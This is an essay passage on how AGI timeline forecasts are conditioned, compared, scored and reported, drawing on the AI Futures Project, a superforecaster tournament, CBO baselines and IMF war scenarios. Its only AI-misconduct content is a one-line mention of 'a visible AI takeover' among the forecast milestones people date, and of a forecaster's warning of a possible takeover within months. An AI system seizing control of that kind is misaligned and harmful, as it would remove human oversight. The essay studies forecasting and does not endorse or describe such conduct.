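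The same update also charts the forecasters' medians from April 2025 to April 2026 under the single label "Superhuman Coder". The 2026 points for Kokotajlo and Lifland come from posts about the automated coder, which is a somewhat weaker milestone. The accompanying text places a median of Jurkovic's for AGI beside them. FutureSearch describes the others as drifting towards its position during 2025. The dates did converge, but not because the forecasters were coming to share one view. Lifland's date had moved largely because he found errors in his models, and FutureSearch's had been late partly because of governments.

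The MIRI essay compared the *AI 2027* chart with graphs from Metaculus and Manifold, both of which had medians in 2031. It called the comparison "apples-to-oranges" because a superhuman coder is not AGI, but still concluded that FutureSearch's forecast roughly agreed with the markets and Lifland's was earlier. It didn't mention that the market forecasts allowed for interruptions, while Lifland's curve probably left them out.

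Lifland has said that he added a year to his coder date to get one for AGI, which makes his AGI median 2031, the same as the markets'. FutureSearch's 2032 date was for the coder, so its AGI date would have been later than the markets'. Converting Lifland's forecast to an unconditional one adds about another year, which makes it slightly later than the markets', though it had seemed earlier before the assumptions were matched.

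The essay does discuss interruptions, but to explain why the most likely year comes before the median. It mentions tariffs on chips, a terrorist attack, a war and sudden regulation, and argues that surprises can slow AI more than they can speed it up. That is true, but a forecast can have a long tail of late dates without such surprises. The AI Futures Model had one with Lifland's settings, mostly because of uncertainty about how hard the problem is.

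Lists of predictions lose even more information. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) reports in its introduction that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Early that year, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said AGI was probably three to five years away, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke of "powerful capabilities" within two or three. Combining their predictions in one sentence leaves out how each man defined the milestone and whether he took war or regulation into account.

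Averaging forecasts is worse than listing them, because the reader can no longer separate the parts. The four published medians in this section average to 2038, which is ten years after the earliest forecast and twelve before the latest, and does not correspond to any single milestone, condition or survey date. Leaving out the Forecasting Research Institute changes the average to 2034. After conversion at the middle risk, the average of all four is 2040 or 2041, which is unconditional but still mixes four definitions. The review of forecasting methods that quoted the AI Impacts medians without their premise did not average them, but its readers could still rank those dates against unconditional ones without noticing the difference.

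Mowshowitz lists some of the events that people date when they talk about "timelines", including the arrival of a system with particular capabilities, the point of no return, a visible AI takeover, and human extinction. His post also covers the forecaster Paul Christiano, who warned of a possible takeover within six to twelve months. On a chart of AGI dates, that warning would be the earliest point by some distance, even though it isn't an AGI forecast.

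### One group, asked two ways

All of these comparisons are between forecasts by different people. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, allows a comparison between forecasts by the same people. Its 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters, forecast the price of computing power, the cost of the largest AI experiment, and how efficiently developers would train AI systems, among other things.

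In a post written with the institute, Hadshar replaced Cotra's inputs to the biological anchors model with the superforecasters' median answers. Cotra's best guess was about a 46% chance that the computation needed for transformative AI would be attainable by 2050. The superforecasters' inputs gave 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100, which puts the median somewhere in the late 2080s.

When a survey at the end of the tournament asked the superforecasters directly, they gave even later dates. In the main tournament, they gave a median chance of 2.75% that economic growth would exceed 15% in a year by 2100, a common sign of transformative AI. (The median expert gave 19%.) Their figure is 95% lower than Cotra's 60%, and the superforecasters' allowance for everything her model leaves out, including wars and bans, may not explain all of the difference.

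Derailments could account for only 17 points of the 57-point gap. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of avoiding all five of their derailments by 2100 at 72%, which would lower the model's 60% to 43%.

Other differences probably explain more. The model estimates when someone could afford a training run, while growth above 15% also requires that the AI gets built, works, and spreads through the economy. An AGI that met every definition in this section could arrive without growth reaching that rate. The superforecasters also didn't estimate how much computation transformative AI needs, because Hadshar kept Cotra's estimates. A forecaster who thought comparisons with the brain were worthless would still have her forecast of chip prices combined with estimates based on those comparisons.

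The model also extrapolates the trends to 2100, although the questions on price and spending ended in 2050 and the one on efficiency in 2030. Some of the inputs were already inaccurate by 2023, judging by Epoch's estimates of actual prices and spending. Not every superforecaster completed the final survey, but using only the inputs of those who did gives the same 35% and 60%.

The inputs probably include some interruptions too. The tournament asked how much the largest AI experiment would cost by 2050 without telling forecasters to assume peace, so a superforecaster who expected a great-power war in the 2040s should have given a lower figure. If so, the 60% is a conditional forecast whose spending curve already includes part of the risk of war, and subtracting the full chance of derailment would count that part twice. Hadshar warns against treating the model's output as the forecasters' overall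 view. A cleaner test would be to ask one group for a date with the no-derailment condition and then a date without it, changing nothing else.

### A new condition or a new opinion

A group can publish an earlier date because it has learned something or because it has stopped counting interruptions, and a chart of its medians doesn't show which. Suppose a group gives AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2030, allowing for interruptions, and thinks they would stop 15% of the arrivals otherwise due by then. If it later leaves interruptions out, its figure rises to 50% divided by 0.85, or 59%. If its curve climbs ten points a year, its median moves about eleven months earlier with no change in the group's beliefs.

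The AI Futures Project adopted its condition in August 2026, in the same post as its updated dates. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was mid-2028 in April and spring 2028 in the August post, and Lifland and colleagues described their timelines as slightly shorter. If Kokotajlo's April figure had included every interruption at the middle risk, removing them would have made it about six weeks earlier, which could be half the change. The effect was probably smaller, because the April figure was already closer to a conditional one. But with a shift this small, a reader can't separate the effect of the new condition from a change in the underlying forecast, and the group's chart of its AGI forecasts since 2021 shows those from before and after the new condition as one continuous series.

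Adding a condition to a forecast can also hide a change in the forecaster's view. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog noticed that Kokotajlo's probability of TED-AI by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%, apparently between the same two updates, and asked why it would fall when stronger models were on the way. Excluding interruptions should have raised the figure slightly. If the 25% had included a small allowance for them, the same view of the technology would have given about 26% under the new condition, so his forecast would really have fallen by about three points instead of two.

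The November condition, "no substantial deliberate slowdown", allows for wars and ordinary friction that the August condition excluded, so the new wording alone would have moved the dates later. Instead, Mowshowitz quotes Lifland as moving his median for the superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, which was a large change of opinion. In August, even the most aggressive of the group's distributions had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by November as much as Lifland and colleagues now infer from METR's report.

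## Choosing, wording and scoring a conditional forecast

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project decided to publish only conditional forecasts, which its members thought more informative than guesses about how far governments might slow AI down. They had a point, because someone who studies chips and algorithms has no special knowledge of Taiwan's elections or of what Congress will do, and an unconditional forecast mixes what she knows with what she doesn't. If two such forecasters publish unconditional probabilities of 49% and 40%, readers can't tell from those numbers whether they disagree about AI or about war.

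Anyone deciding on a halt also needs a conditional forecast. Section 1's invented forecaster gave AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2032 without an interruption, 15% with one, and 43% overall. Suppose the interruption is a halt that Congress is debating, with a 20% chance of passing. The halt would lower the chance of AGI by 35 points. A legislator who has only the 43% sees a drop of 28 points, because that figure already counts on the halt happening one time in five. If h is the chance of the halt,

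P(A) − P(A | halt) = (1 − h) × [P(A | no halt) − P(A | halt)].

The error grows as the halt becomes more likely. At h = 90%, the overall forecast is 18.5%, and the halt seems to prevent only 3.5 points. If the forecaster were certain that the bill would pass, the halt would seem to prevent nothing.

On the other hand, most people who have to plan for AGI can't choose which risks apply to them, and an unconditional forecast allows for all of them. It can also be scored whatever happens, since AGI will either have arrived by the end of 2032 or not. And it has no condition for readers to forget. Someone who remembers only "50%" from the conditional forecast will mistake it for the unconditional probability, which is 43%. Many readers of the AI Impacts surveys have made the same kind of mistake.

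Neither argument is a reason to publish only one kind of forecast. The AI Futures Project's worry about guesswork is fair, since section 5's estimates for a policy halt before 2033 ranged from 4% to 30%. But if the forecaster won't guess, her readers have to, and most of them know less than she does about how a halt and fast progress might be correlated.

### A legislator, a pension fund and a safety researcher

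A legislator weighing a pause needs a forecast that assumes no new law but allows for everything else that could affect progress. "As fast as is technically feasible" assumes too much for her purpose, because voting the bill down wouldn't prevent wars or make companies less cautious. If the 50% holds only at full technical speed, and war and ordinary caution bring it down to 45% when Congress does nothing, then a pause that cut the chance to 15% would lower it by 30 percentage points, not 35. She also needs the forecaster to estimate the chance supposing that Congress does nothing, which differs from the chance after learning that it did nothing (section 6).

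A pension fund has to pay its pensioners in 2040 whether or not there has been a war, so it needs the unconditional forecast. In section 6's worked example, the chance of AGI by 2040 was 82% without interruptions and 77% with them. Few funds would change their investments over a 5-point difference, but they might over the 44% chance of at least one derailing event by 2040, which the conditional forecast also leaves out. That 44% comes from compounding a 4% yearly risk.

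Those events would also hit the fund's investments directly. The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) described a sell-off of AI shares across Asia on 13 October that left South Korea's main stock index down 5.5% at the close. One day's fall is weak evidence, but a fund full of AI shares would probably lose the most in scenarios where AGI comes late. The fund therefore needs the odds of each kind of interruption as well as the blended curve.

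At the end of 2026 the safety researcher has to choose between a two-year project and a more valuable five-year one, and either is worthless if AGI arrives before she finishes. On section 6's invented curve, the short project has an 80% chance of finishing before AGI if the forecast assumes no interruptions, and 81% if it allows for them. The long project's chances are 53% and 58%, respectively. Under the first forecast, she should start the long project if it is worth more than 1.5 times as much as the short one. Under the second, it needs to be worth more than 1.4 times as much. The choice of forecast changes her decision only if the long project's value falls between those two thresholds.

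A researcher choosing whether to start with a short project or a long one should go by the conditional forecast, which assumes no interruption, if an interruption would leave both choices about equally good. For example, if a five-year delay begins while she is working on the short project, she can do the long one afterwards, so her choice depends on the futures without a delay. A depression might be an exception, because if it ended her funding she would be better off having finished the short project. The conditional forecast can't help a researcher building tools to verify a treaty judge whether her work will matter, because that depends mainly on governments agreeing to a halt, which the forecast assumes won't happen.

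### What the Congressional Budget Office publishes

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what bills would cost, has published conditional forecasts for legislators for decades. Its "baseline" projects federal spending, revenue and deficits for the current year and the next ten, assuming that tax and spending laws generally stay as they are. Congress measures each bill against this baseline. CBO's *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office’s Baseline Projections and Cost Estimates* describes the projections as the agency's best estimates of how the budget would evolve if existing laws didn't change. In presentation slides, CBO (2021) stated that the baseline "is not a forecast of future budgetary outcomes", which depend on what Congress does next.

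CBO holds only the law fixed and forecasts the economy, including interest-rate cuts by the Federal Reserve and faster productivity growth as companies adopt AI. The legislator weighing a pause needs the same kind of forecast, one that holds her own decision fixed and predicts everything else.

The condition also has cut-off dates. CBO (2026) based its February 2026 outlook on trade policy as of 20 November 2025 and tax and spending laws as of 14 January 2026. If the projection proves wrong, readers can check whether the laws or trade policy changed after those dates.

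CBO also separates changes in the law from its other revisions. Between January 2025 and February 2026, its projected deficits for 2026–2035 grew by $1.4 trillion. It estimated that the 2025 tax and spending act added $4.7 trillion, immigration measures added $0.5 trillion, and higher tariffs subtracted $3.0 trillion. Together these changes added $2.2 trillion, so everything else must have lowered the projection by about $0.8 trillion. A similar breakdown from the AI Futures Project would have shown readers how much of its August revision came from the new condition.

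Even this well-established condition has exceptions. According to *Separating "Current Law" from A "Do Nothing" Baseline*, by the budget watchdog CRFB, CBO's baseline differs in several ways from what would happen if Congress passed no new laws, because lawmakers wrote the rules to make it a more useful benchmark. The word "generally" in CBO's description covers those differences.

The Congressional Budget Office's outlook gives no odds that current laws will stay unchanged, even though a single act in 2025 moved its projection by trillions of dollars. Congress doesn't need those odds because it decides whether the laws change. Readers of an AGI forecast have no such control over a war, so AGI forecasters can't leave out the odds that their condition holds.

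### What the IMF publishes

The IMF's forecasts depend on events that nobody controls. In April 2026, weeks into the war in Iran, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) replaced the usual baseline with a "reference forecast", which assumed that the war would have "limited duration, intensity, and scope" and that the disruption would fade by the middle of the year. The IMF also published what it would have expected without the war (3.4% global growth in 2026) and two scenarios for a longer war.

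| IMF forecast | Assumption | Average oil price in 2026 | Global growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, April | War lasts a few more weeks; Gulf exports normal by mid-2026 | $82 | 3.1% |
| Adverse scenario, April | Energy prices jump, then mostly fall back in 2027 | About $100 | 2.5% |
| Severe scenario, April | Energy prices jump further and stay high through 2027 | About $110 | About 2% |
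| Baseline, October | Strait of Hormuz reopens in March 2027 | $96 | 3.1% |

The IMF also estimated the risks around its April forecast, including a 25% chance that global growth would fall below 2% in 2026 and a 35% chance of an American recession. It drew shocks from past data, sampled bad years more often than they had occurred, and emphasized the oil crises of the 1970s. These estimates are the closest thing in the April report to an unconditional forecast.

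But the April report gave no probability that the war would be short. The IMF warned only that the worse scenarios became more likely as fighting continued. On the day the report came out, the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, told reporters that the world was "somewhere in between" the reference and adverse scenarios (bdnews24, 2026). Readers who saw only the headline 3.1% therefore wouldn't have known that his own best guess was already lower.

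The October assumption is much easier to check. According to Global Times' *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026), the IMF assumed that the strait would reopen in March 2027 and that conditions would be broadly back to normal by October 2027. Anyone can check whether the strait is open on a given date, whereas "limited scope" is a matter of opinion. The IMF also assumed that the boom in AI demand would "moderate", which is similarly hard to check. The October edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) lists its assumptions about oil prices, exchange rates and government policy before the first chapter, which includes a chart comparing past forecasts with what happened.

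### When the condition fails

A conditional forecast is void if its condition fails, so it gets neither credit nor blame. The IMF's April forecast shows why it shouldn't get credit. The war lasted longer than the forecast assumed, yet in October the IMF still expected growth of 3.1%, matching its April figure, as Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026) reported. Oil prices came out closer to the adverse scenario, but strong AI investment helped to offset the damage (section 4). Counting the April forecast as correct would give credit for two errors that happened to cancel.

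Voiding also tempts a forecaster with a vague condition to excuse a miss by finding something that broke the condition. In 2026 alone, she could have pointed to a war, an oil shock and three pauses in AI training. Expecting to excuse misses would also distort the probability she publishes. As the closed platform example in section 3 showed, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the share of hits among the futures that count. If she thinks the chance is 50% but expects to excuse half of her misses, that share is 50 out of 75, or 67%.

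A very strict condition causes the same trouble. OpenAI paused training in September 2026, a month after the AI Futures Project adopted its condition of full technical speed. Read literally, the condition failed at that point, and nothing that happened afterwards could count against the August forecasts. The group probably doesn't mean it that literally, but its readers can't tell how large a pause would make the condition fail.

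If the condition fails, the forecast has to be void whether or not AGI arrived. On section 6's curve, AGI has a 55% chance of arriving by the end of 2032 if nothing interrupts. If arrivals counted even when a war broke the condition, while misses in those futures were void, 58% of the scored futures would be hits. A forecaster might reasonably object to losing credit for AGI in 2028 because a war started in 2031. Scoring each year on the curve separately solves this. The forecast for the end of 2028 is scored at that date if the condition has held until then, and the war voids only the forecasts for 2031 onwards.

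No such rule fixes the bias that arises because halts are more likely when AI advances quickly. In section 6's example with fast and slow worlds, the correct full-speed forecast was 50%, but AGI arrives in only 43% of the futures that get scored. A forecaster who correctly answered 50% will therefore look overconfident.

Scoring a forecast's intermediate predictions as well as its final one helps. The AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 in February 2026, and in August it estimated that progress was running at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Those grades would remain valid even if a treaty were signed in 2029.

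When an assumption turns out to be wrong by a measurable amount, the IMF has a method for estimating how much of the forecast miss it caused. In April 2025 the IMF forecast global growth of 2.8% for that year, assuming American tariffs of about 25%. Tariffs came out lower and growth reached 3.4%. IMF staff later used an economic model to attribute about a quarter of the 0.6-point miss, or roughly 0.15 points, to the smaller effect of tariffs, and the rest to other causes, such as easier borrowing and AI investment. An AGI forecaster whose model includes computing power could do the same after a chip shortage, by rerunning the model with the number of chips companies actually received to see what date it gives.

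A forecaster who misses can claim that the condition failed. The best protection against this excuse is to publish the odds that the condition holds and score those too. A common rule squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave AGI 50% and missed scores 0.25. If she had also given her condition a 95% chance of holding, claiming that it failed would give her a score of 0.90 on that forecast. She could reduce this penalty by giving the condition lower odds in advance, but readers would then see how much probability her headline forecast leaves out.

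### Rewriting "no major catastrophe"

A condition is checkable if it names an event, a severity threshold, a date and a judge. For a forecast of AGI by the end of 2032, "no major catastrophe" could become:

> This forecast is void if a war, blockade, pandemic or natural disaster cuts worldwide shipments of AI chips, measured in computing power, to less than half their level a year earlier for two quarters in a row. Both quarters must end by 31 December 2032. Three named people who had no part in the forecast will decide whether this has happened by majority vote within 90 days, using chipmakers' published accounts. If they reach no decision, the forecast stands.

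The threshold concerns chips, one of the AI inputs that section 4 suggested measuring. Half is an arbitrary level. A forecaster who chooses a quarter instead will have fewer void forecasts but will have to allow for more disasters in the curve itself.

Under this test, a forecast clearly still stands after a short company pause. When Anthropic put off pretraining its next model in November 2026, for example, none of the listed events had happened and chips kept shipping. The forecaster therefore has to allow for such pauses in her curve.

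The war in Iran is a listed event but doesn't reach the threshold, because spending on AI infrastructure kept growing through it. If the condition had been "no major catastrophe", a forecaster could have argued that the war broke it or that it didn't.

A war that shut Taiwan's chip factories for a year would almost certainly void the forecast. A six-week blockade would not, because even if it stopped every shipment in the world, it would remove six of the 26 weeks in a half-year, or 23%. A war that began in November 2032 would not void the forecast either, because it would come too late to explain a miss.

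The clause deliberately leaves out depressions. If investors lost faith because AI had stopped improving, chip orders might well halve, and a clause that included depressions would then excuse the forecaster for having been too optimistic. A depression with some other cause would be bad luck for her, but it is rare enough that she can account for it in her forecast curve.

Policy halts need a separate clause because people disagree about whether a treaty is a catastrophe. The clause could void the forecast if a law or an agreement barred at least two of the three developers with the most computing power from training more capable models for six months or longer. The pauses of 2026 fall well short of that threshold. But this clause would not cover a law that let developers train new models and kept those models out of AI research for nine months, which is one of the AI Futures Project's proposals.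 A forecaster who wants to exclude such a law has to name it. The group's November wording, "no substantial deliberate slowdown", does not make clear whether such a law would count.

### The minimum report

A conditional forecast should come with the conditional curve, the condition, the forecaster's probability that the condition holds, and the resulting unconditional curve. The table gives these for the invented example in section 6, which has a 4% yearly risk of a five-year delay. Readers can work out the last column themselves.

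| AGI by the end of | Chance if the condition holds | Chance that the condition holds until then | Unconditional chance | Implied chance if the condition fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 20% | 92% | 19% | 5% |
| 2030 | 40% | 85% | 36% | 14% |
| 2032 | 55% | 78% | 49% | 25% |
| 2040 | 82% | 56% | 77% | 71% |

The implied chance comes from turning section 1's two-case sum around:

P(A | not N) = [P(A) − P(N) × P(A | N)] / P(not N).

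For 2032, before rounding, this is (48.5 − 43.1) / 21.7, or 25%. The column shows what the forecaster believes about the futures she set aside. A reader who thinks a war over Taiwan would delay the field by fifteen years will find 71% by 2040 far too high, and will know that he disagrees with the forecaster about the length of the delay rather than about AI progress.

The column also helps forecasters find mistakes. In the example with fast and slow worlds, the full-speed forecast was 50%, the chance of no halt was 77.5% and the unconditional forecast was 33.5%. These figures imply an impossible −23% chance of AGI after a halt. Either the forecaster has made an arithmetical error, or she thinks halts are more likely when AI is advancing fast. If she does think this, she should say so and give the chance of a halt in futures where AGI would otherwise have arrived, which was 33% in that example.

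A forecaster who is too uncertain about the odds to give a single number can give a range. If she thinks policy halts would prevent between 4% and 30% of the arrivals otherwise due by the end of 2032, her conditional 55% becomes an unconditional 39% to 53%. This range is wide, but it reflects her view, which readers would otherwise have to guess.

The unconditional figure should come first, because people will still quote only one number. A full forecast for a single date fits in one sentence: "There is a 49% chance of AGI by the end of 2032, or 55% if no war, blockade, pandemic or natural disaster halves the supply of AI chips, a condition that is 78% likely to hold."
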